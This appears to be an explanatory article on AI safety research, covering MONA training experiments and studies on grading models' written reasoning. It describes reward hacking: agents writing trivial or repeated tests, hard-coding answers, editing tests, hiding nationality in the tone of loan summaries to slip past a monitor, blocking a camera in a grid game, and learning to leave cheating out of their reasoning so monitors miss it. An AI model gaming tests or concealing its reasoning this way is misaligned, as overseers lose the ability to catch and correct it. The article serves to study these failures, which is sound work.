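In the first experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, had to help define its own success. It received a short programming problem and worked in two steps:

1. It wrote ten tests, each with an input and the expected output. Another copy of the model graded whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem.
2. It saw the problem and its own tests and wrote a program. Its reward was the share of those tests that the program passed, minus 0.002 for each character of code.

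The grade for the tests counted a tenth as much as the grade for the program. The researchers left out coverage to imitate an overseer who can check only part of an agent's work. They measured real success with tests that they did not use in training.

Suppose the model's programs pass 60% of a thorough set of tests and all of a trivial set. If every test is correct, and we ignore the penalty for length, the two kinds of training give the test-writing step these rewards:

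| Tests | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Credit to test-writing, ordinary training | Credit to test-writing, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Trivial | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training favours trivial tests over thorough ones. MONA favours neither, because its grader doesn't reward thoroughness. A MONA agent that writes thorough tests probably learned to do so in earlier training.

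Farquhar and colleagues trained ten agents with each method. After 300 to 400 training steps, both kinds of agent wrote better programs than at the start, but their tests had begun to differ. In one problem, the agents had to write a program that capitalises the first and last letter of every word in a text. The ordinary agent tested its program on single words and an empty text, while the MONA agent also tried whole sentences and single letters.

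By about 500 steps, the ordinary agent was cheating openly. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order. Its program returned the list unchanged and passed every test. Leaving out the sorting command also saved eight characters, which added 0.016 to the reward. Later in training, it settled on repeating one test and writing a program that always returned the same value. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list.

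The ordinary agents earned more of the measured reward, but the MONA agents did better on the separate tests. Both kinds of agent tried writing trivial tests during training, and only ordinary training reinforced this.

The setup was somewhat artificial. Gemini already solved such problems well, so the researchers left room for improvement by telling it to act as a bad programmer and write incorrect solutions. They believe this had subtle effects on what the model tried and learned. A developer who noticed the trivial tests could also have fixed the problem by grading test coverage, but MONA is meant for cases in which nobody notices the problem.

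MONA did not stop every form of cheating. In the second step, the model can see the tests, so it can write a program that recognises each test input and returns the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues report that a MONA agent sometimes did this, although the penalty for long programs eventually made it a poor strategy. MONA has no effect on cheating that takes only one step, such as this or a chatbot flattering a user and immediately getting a good rating.

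The researchers argue that single-step hacks are usually easier to detect and do less damage, as long as developers keep the steps small enough to evaluate. An overseer can judge one message to an airline customer more reliably than a forty-minute call. But a single step, such as a payment to the wrong account, can still do a lot of harm.

### Hidden nationality in loan summaries

In the second experiment, the model first summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers invented the applications so that every Welsh applicant deserved a loan and no English applicant did. Judging applicants by whether their income exceeded their expenses gave the right answer only 70% of the time. The researchers wanted the model to ignore nationality, so a monitor penalised any hint of it in the summary.

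A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1. An agent that ignored nationality could be right at most 70% of the time, for an average reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. MONA agents reached about that level. Ordinary agents scored almost perfectly, which required using nationality, yet the monitor hardly ever penalised them.

The ordinary agents passed on the information through the tone of the summary. One applicant, a 38-year-old teacher, earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the application called her Welsh, the summary included praise for her "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only her nationality to English, it included a warning that she had very little disposable income. When they switched nationality across the test applications but kept the correct answers the same, the ordinary agents' scores fell sharply, while the MONA agents' scores did not change.

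The ordinary agent learned its trick in stages. Early in training, a separate copy of the original model could use the agent's summaries well, so the two steps needed little coordination. Later, the agent read its own summaries better than the copy did. By then, it had learned to write the signal in one step and decode it in the other.

In this experiment, rewarding how the task was performed was not enough. The ordinary agents' reward depended partly on the monitor's grades for their summaries. But the reward for the decision also trained the summary step, so the agents learned to convey nationality in a form that the monitor missed.

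### Blocking the camera

The third experiment used a simple computer game on a four-by-four grid. The agent was meant to push one of two boxes into a hole. It received a reward of 1 for each box it pushed in and lost 0.01 for each move. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going into the hole. The agent could therefore get a higher reward by first using a box to block the camera and then pushing both boxes in.

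With accurate approval, agents that looked only one step ahead pushed in one box. Agents that looked far enough ahead blocked the camera. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agents had to look further ahead to complete the task reliably, but even with large errors there was a range of horizons at which they performed well without cheating. This range was longer in a harder version of the task, where blocking the camera took more boxes. Developers who don't know what the hack is can't work out where the range ends, so they would have to choose a short horizon to be safe.

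The researchers also trained neural networks on the game. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final rates from their published data. Ordinary agents cheated in 91.5% of games and did the task as intended in 7.7%, while MONA agents never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9%. When the researchers started with an agent that always cheated, training it with MONA stopped the cheating, so the method does more than keep agents from discovering the trick.

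But the approval came from a program that had already solved the game in the intended way. The experiment shows that good approval removes the incentive to cheat, though not that a human overseer could give equally good approval for a task she can't solve.

A fourth experiment was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at low prices. The agents tried this, and some signalled their limits through the size of their opening bids, but they settled on competing honestly under both methods.

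### Approval that depends on results

An overseer might want to check her judgement by seeing how an action turns out. Farquhar and colleagues tested a cautious version of this in the loan task. A copy of the model that no longer learned read each summary and made the decision, and the reward for that decision served as the approval for the summary. Although the agent had no later step of its own to prepare for, it learned to sway the copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality affected the decisions again.

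They describe a range of ways to produce approval, which become less safe as results play a larger part:

| Basis for approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how she would finish the task herself | She rejects plans that she couldn't carry out |
| She predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | She misses good actions that she doesn't understand |
| She asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a successful hack and rate it highly |
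| She finishes the task and looks at the result | The agent can nudge her into completing a hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulation | Any hack that works in the simulation earns approval |
| The agent finishes the task in the real world | This is ordinary training |

The main experiments used the second method, which the researchers expect will often be the right one. The risk of using the prediction market is less obvious. Traders who noticed the hidden nationality in a loan summary would expect a correct decision, so they would bet on a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without learning why it would succeed.

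### Good strategies that nobody foresees

In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo baffled experts with move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. The move looked like a blunder but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer judging the move before seeing its result would have rated it poorly, so an agent trained by approval would probably never have learned to play it.

Farquhar and colleagues accept this limitation. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a strange move that wins is a good move. When the measure of success is imperfect, a strange strategy that scores well may be brilliant or may exploit a flaw in the measure, and the overseer may be unable to tell which. MONA gives up the brilliant strategies to avoid the exploits, which is a poor trade in Go but may be a good one for an agent that manages a company's money.

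Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks the loss in performance could be much larger. In the comments on the post by Farquhar and colleagues, he mentions that he wrote a sceptical account of the same idea about two years earlier, and Shah agrees that it is the same idea. Byrnes accepts that approval removes the direct reward for schemes that play out in the real world, but he doubts that an agent trained this way could accomplish much.

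In Byrnes's example, an AI system designing an aircraft proposes to email the bolt supplier and ask at what temperature it tempers its steel. Even if this is the right question, an overseer who hasn't followed the design work can't tell it from a thousand other plausible ones, and the agent has no separate incentive to choose it. To judge the proposal well, the overseer might have to repeat much of the project. The problem is worst for steps that gather information, because their value depends on what the agent has already worked out. Byrnes thought the loss in performance might be zero for the systems of the time but very high for systems powerful enough to transform the economy.

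Shah answered a similar worry from another reader with the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. A careless overseer might approve a click on "Menu" when the agent should have clicked "Book". She would then approve going back, and would be unlikely to make the same mistake again. Shah would also let her see the immediate result of each click. He expects such an agent to be somewhat inefficient but still useful. That is plausible for booking a table, where the overseer knows what to do, but it doesn't answer Byrnes's objection about work the agent understands better than she does.

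Richard Ngo, whose criticism Farquhar and colleagues also cite, questions whether looking one step ahead adds any safety. For any approval score M, there is a reward

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ · max M(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next situation and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. An ordinary, far-sighted agent that maximises R chooses the same actions as a myopic agent that maximises M. If an overseer approves of actions because she expects them to lead to a certain result, her agent may therefore learn the same plans as one trained on that result.

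The formula shows that myopia alone doesn't make an agent safe. Any protection has to come from limiting rewards to consequences that the overseer predicted and endorsed. Ngo doubts that this limit protects much, because an overseer who can predict enough to train a capable agent may also be swayed by what she predicts. He imagines an AI system that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to imagine the rest of the book, and the propaganda may persuade her as she does. The summaries similarly swayed the frozen model when it completed the loan task. In the main loan experiment, the MONA agents learned to make decent decisions even though the monitor made no such prediction, but that task had only two steps.

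Byrnes adds that an agent may develop long-term aims even if training never rewards them directly. An overseer cares about the future, so an agent that predicts her approval has to think about the future too, and it might come to prefer some futures to others. Farquhar and colleagues agree that MONA does not guarantee that this won't happen.

### When to use it

In early 2025, the researchers advised against using MONA to train the agents of the time. Those agents were weak and did mostly low-stakes work, so developers could still notice reward hacks and correct the reward. The paper recommends improving monitoring first. This advice doesn't necessarily apply to the much more capable agents of late 2026.

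Even then, the paper allowed for exceptions. A developer might need MONA if even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and the monitor can't be trusted to catch them all. In the paper's example, an agent trained to make money online discovers it can email people ransomware, which locks their files until they pay. A scanner detects the malicious code. If the developers then penalise the agent whenever the scanner raises an alarm, ordinary training may teach it to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compressing the code would earn no reward unless it looked useful to the overseer. The paper compares training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

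The largest open question is whether approval from a realistic, imperfect overseer can train a capable agent. Heath ran a small test of this in March 2026, using the camera game. He replaced the perfect approval with two simple models trained on example games. One predicted the probability of intended behaviour and the other the probability of cheating, and the approval was the first probability minus the second. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of games and failed in the rest.

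Heath acknowledges that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat. He also trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most versions only once. With longer training, the agent might have learned to do the task or to block the camera. One of his two models had also learned from labelled examples of cheating, so this overseer had already been trained to detect the hack. The result therefore provides little evidence on whether MONA achieves its main aim, which is to prevent hacks that the overseer can't recognise.

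## What happens when a model's written reasoning is graded

Most current agents write out their reasoning before they act, so an overseer can often read that reasoning as well as judge the actions. For a language model, "process" can therefore mean either the actions it takes, such as looking up a record, editing a file or messaging a customer, or the text in which it works out what to do.

Suppose the airline's agent writes "She can't remember her email, so I'll skip the check" and then changes the booking. If a grader takes away reward because the agent never looked up the caller, the agent has to start looking callers up to avoid the penalty. If the grader takes away reward for the sentence instead, the agent can avoid the penalty by leaving the sentence out and still skipping the check. An impostor would still get the booking changed, and the airline would have lost its clearest warning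 that the agent was skipping checks.

### What overseers learn from the reasoning

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, measured how useful such warnings are. While OpenAI was training what was then its most advanced model, they had an older model, GPT-4o, read the new model's runs on programming tasks. The new model had to change code so that it passed a set of tests. It found two shortcuts that worked in nearly every task. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the testing software skip them.

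When GPT-4o was given only the model's actions and final output, it caught 60% of these shortcuts. When it was also given the reasoning, it caught 95%, although it was much worse at programming than the monitored model. In one run, the monitored model wrote that the tests checked only one function and that a real solution would be hard, then wrote that it could make the function always return "true".

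Baker and colleagues suggest that because models learn from human text, the reasoning that helps them solve a problem tends to be in ordinary language about that problem. A model that has just written that it will skip some tests is also more likely to skip them. This openness is a by-product of training on results, not something the model was directly trained to show, and it may not last if it lowers the model's reward.

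The 95% figure covers only two shortcuts, which the researchers could find afterwards with a simple text search. The monitor also flagged rarer tricks, such as copying expected values out of the test files. The researchers had found few shortcuts that the monitor missed, but they had not looked systematically.

### How a penalty can teach silence

A small example shows what a penalty on the text rewards. Suppose a programming agent passes the tests in 40% of its honest attempts and always passes if it edits the tests. Passing is worth 1, and the penalty is 0.8. The average rewards are then:

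| Behaviour | Reward for passing only | Penalty for mentioning the shortcut | Penalty for taking the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Shortcut, mentioned in the reasoning | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The penalty for mentioning the shortcut means that honest work gets more reward than a shortcut the agent mentions, but a shortcut it doesn't mention still gets the most. If the agent mentions nearly all its shortcuts, training will at first push it towards honest work. But once it happens to take a few without mentioning them, training will reinforce those runs because they score highest.

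A penalty for taking the shortcut avoids this problem, but the grader then has to detect the shortcut from the agent's actions. This is often difficult, so developers are tempted to grade the reasoning.

Baker and colleagues saw much the same sequence when they trained a less advanced model on similar programming tasks. They left the tests editable but told the model not to change them. They counted a run as cheating if its code passed every test but failed at least one after they undid the model's changes to the tests.

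One agent was rewarded only for passing the tests. It soon learned to edit them and openly wrote in its reasoning that it would do so. Halfway through training, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught almost every case. A second agent was rewarded only if it passed the tests and the monitor raised no alarm. It cheated less than the first agent and wrote more genuine solutions. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and by then the monitor caught almost none of it. In one run, the second agent's reasoning discussed several possible fixes and which files to check, and then the agent edited a test so that it would pass whatever the code did.

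A developer who cared only about the amount of cheating might still choose the second agent. However, the researchers knew how much it cheated only because they had built tasks in which a program could detect one particular trick. On ordinary tasks, a developer would see the monitor flag little or nothing and could easily conclude that the cheating had stopped.

The experiment also made hiding easier than usual. Editing a test takes little planning, and a monitor that also saw the agent's actions would have a good chance of noticing it. Complicated shortcuts may be hard to carry out without writing down a plan, but Baker and colleagues expect this difficulty to lessen as models become able to do more without written reasoning.

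They also used the monitor as a filter after training. Each agent attempted a task until the monitor accepted a solution, up to 32 times. Early in training, the agent trained against the monitor produced more genuine solutions than the agent trained only to pass, and cheated no more often. About a quarter of the way through, cheating rose quickly among the monitor-trained agent's accepted solutions, while it stayed low for the other agent. But midway through training, the agent trained only to pass often had no solution accepted in 32 attempts, because it cheated so often and its reasoning revealed the cheating. For many companies, that would still be better than accepting a cheat, since a person can take over a task that the filter rejects.

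### Google's accidental penalty

In October 2026, Google described a similar effect in a run that nobody had designed as an experiment. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally reached a model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the measurements. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Over the course of training:

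- the frequency of shortcut-related wording in the reasoning fell by 61%
- signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%
- the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%

The 61% and 26% are changes relative to the start of training. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought shortcuts had fallen by more than half, but its solutions suggested they had become more common.

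If the number of shortcuts rose in line with the signs of them, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end. On that assumption, silent shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, while shortcuts that the model mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80, a much smaller fall than the 61% drop in wording. The model may have still mentioned its shortcuts but in fewer words. It may also have stopped discussing shortcuts it considered but rejected. A model that writes "I could hard-code the answer, but that would be cheating" and then solves the problem properly has done nothing wrong, but a grader that reacts to the wording might still penalise it.

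Google compared this with a similar run in which the grader could not see the reasoning, and in that run shortcut-related wording stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in wording. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused more shortcuts, because the published comparison covers only wording, and agents often find more shortcuts as they train, whether or not the grader sees the reasoning.

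The effect was also milder than in OpenAI's experiment. Even at the end, the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts, so reading its reasoning would still have been useful. One likely reason for the milder effect is that OpenAI's agent lost its whole reward whenever the monitor raised an alarm, while Google's penalty may have been weaker or applied less consistently.

Dragan and Popa cite the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Some models may be especially good at adapting to such a penalty. Discussing the finding in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better than any other current model at controlling what its reasoning contains when asked. Nobody knew this when the model was released because the benchmark for it did not yet exist. The ability to control reasoning on request probably makes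 it easier for a model to learn to hide things, though it doesn't mean that the model does so.

### Why checking a proof is different

Process reward models also grade written reasoning, and in mathematics they have helped systems find more right answers. These graders rewarded something different from those in Google's study, which is why the two findings seem to conflict.

When a grader marks "there are 2 days in a day" as wrong, the solver has to replace the sentence with a correct step, because deleting it would leave a gap in the argument. A reader can check that step on the page, and a valid derivation stays valid however the solver came up with it.

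An agent that writes "I'll edit the tests" in its reasoning is accurately stating what it is going to do, which the overseer wants to know. Penalizing that sentence makes the reasoning less informative without improving the work. It is therefore useful to distinguish between checking whether a step is valid and punishing an admitted intention.

A mathematical grader can also make the mistake of penalizing the admission of a guess rather than the missing derivation. Suppose a solver writes "I can't derive this, so I'll guess 12." If the grader deducts marks for the missing derivation, the solver needs to supply one to earn them back, whereas a solver who loses marks for the word "guess" can simply write "12" and leave out the admission.

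The mathematical studies also provide little evidence about whether models learn to hide their reasoning when it is graded. The solver in *Let's Verify Step by Step* was never trained on the reward models' scores, and *Math-Shepherd* did not test whether an overseer could still learn from its solvers' reasoning, so neither result rules out a loss of information.

Baker and colleagues classify rewards based on a reasoning monitor as process-based supervision. They argue that such rewards complicate the usual view that supervising the process makes a model safer and easier to understand. As one compromise, they suggest supervising only part of the reasoning. For example, a developer could let a model think freely, then ask it for a proof and grade only the proof. It makes sense to hold the proof to a standard because, like a message to a customer, it is something people will use.

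Training a model to write its mathematical reasoning in a different style may make it harder to monitor. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) trained models on mathematical reasoning that GPT-5.5 had rewritten in the voices of different personas. The models became harder to monitor even though the training included no instruction to hide anything and no monitor to evade. Explicit instructions to hide increased the effect. The models' reasoning remained more informative in longer agent tasks and in side tasks that needed a lot of thought, and prompts asking for transparency helped in several settings. The models learned from rewritten examples rather than from a grader's scores, so this is indirect evidence about grading. Still, a developer who wants to reward tidy or polite reasoning should check what else the reward changes.

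### Grading only actions and answers

The case for leaving reasoning ungraded is that developers need some evidence about a model that it hasn't been trained to make look better. *The Most Forbidden Technique*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, argues that developers who train on the signal they use for oversight will lose sight of what matters most about the model. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) is more moderate. It describes monitoring as promising but imperfect and possibly fragile, and asks developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

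Under this policy, developers still reward how a task is done, but they judge only the agent's actions and answers. The airline would penalise a booking change made without a lookup, but would not grade the agent's private remarks about the caller. When the reasoning reveals a shortcut, developers can fix the task instead of punishing the model for revealing it. OpenAI did this during its main training run, and the model's use of the two widespread shortcuts fell quickly once the bugs behind them were fixed.

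Repairs of this kind can still slightly discourage a model from writing about its shortcuts. If developers fix only the shortcuts that the model writes about, the ones it doesn't mention keep earning rewards. Baker and colleagues raised this possibility but had found no evidence that it was happening.

Leaving reasoning ungraded also has drawbacks. A developer gives up the early improvement that OpenAI measured. The raw reasoning may also be unfit to show customers, since a model might go through the details of a dangerous request before refusing it. Baker and colleagues suggest showing customers a summary written by another model. They also warn against penalising long reasoning to save money, because the model might then do more of its thinking without writing it down.

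Hiding a model's reasoning from the grader may not fully protect it from the effects of grading. In the REINFORCE formula, one reward adjusts the probability of every action in a run, and each word a reasoning model writes is an action. A penalty calculated from the answer therefore also affects the reasoning before it. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* (2025) tested this by training Qwen3-4B, a small model, on text puzzles. The model earned reward for correct answers and lost some each time a certain word appeared in its final output. The word disappeared from the reasoning too, but the behaviour it referred to continued.

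The research note suggests one reason for this. An answer depends on the reasoning before it, so harmless-looking reasoning makes a harmless-looking answer more likely, and training reinforces both. Baker and colleagues had also warned that training pressure on answers could affect the reasoning, because the same network writes both. This effect is not inevitable, since hiding the reasoning from the grader was enough to keep the wording roughly constant in Google's comparison run. Penalising an action, such as a skipped lookup, is probably safer in this respect than penalising a word, because an agent can't avoid the penalty by changing its vocabulary.

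Developers can also break the policy without noticing. Google's penalty was an accident, and Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes similar accidents at Anthropic. Redwood, a research organisation, is especially concerned about measurements that developers mean to keep separate from training. If training has influenced those measurements, an unsafe model may look safe. A company that wants to leave reasoning ungraded therefore needs software that removes the reasoning from transcripts before grading, and regular checks that the software works.

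*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* gives a reason not to ignore the reasoning altogether. Its researchers removed every solution that took a shortcut from a set of training examples, but models trained on the remaining examples still learned to take shortcuts, possibly because the reasoning in those examples often mentioned the tests. In the comments, one of the researchers guessed that halving these mentions would weaken the effect by 40% for GPT-4o-mini and by 70% for the other models, but this had not been tested. The finding also concerns examples that a model imitates. A developer can choose those examples carefully and still leave the model's own reasoning ungraded during reinforcement learning.

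### Grading lightly, or for what the reasoning reveals

Another position is to grade the reasoning a little and stop before the model learns to hide its cheating. The early gains in OpenAI's results give this some support, but it is hard to know when to stop. Baker and colleagues could see when hiding began because they had a separate measure of cheating. They say developers with such a measure for every task could stop in time and get a better agent that was equally safe. Without one, they think it may be safer to use the reasoning only for monitoring.

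Developers might also reward reasoning for being informative, which would reverse the usual pressure. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) tried this on a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned to write reasoning that hid its cheating. Its short programs passed the tests it could see but often failed others. A monitor reading the reasoning caught only 1.4% of the cheating. After a simple version of the new training, the monitor caught 54.5%, but it also flagged 20.1% of solutions that weren't cheating.

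The full method added a constraint to the training and made the monitor more useful. Both versions also reduced cheating, and with the full method, the share of programs that passed the separate tests rose from 11.2% to 48.6%. The monitor's improvement is encouraging because it suggests that grading reasoning need not make it less revealing. But the model was small, the tasks were simple, and the simple version still left nearly half of the cheating undetected. A more capable model might also learn to write reasoning that seems informative but leaves out what matters.

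All these approaches can affect only the reasoning that a model writes down. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, September 2026) reports that safety researchers think OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. As models do more of their reasoning outside visible text, grading what they write will achieve less, and leaving it ungraded will preserve less for overseers to read.
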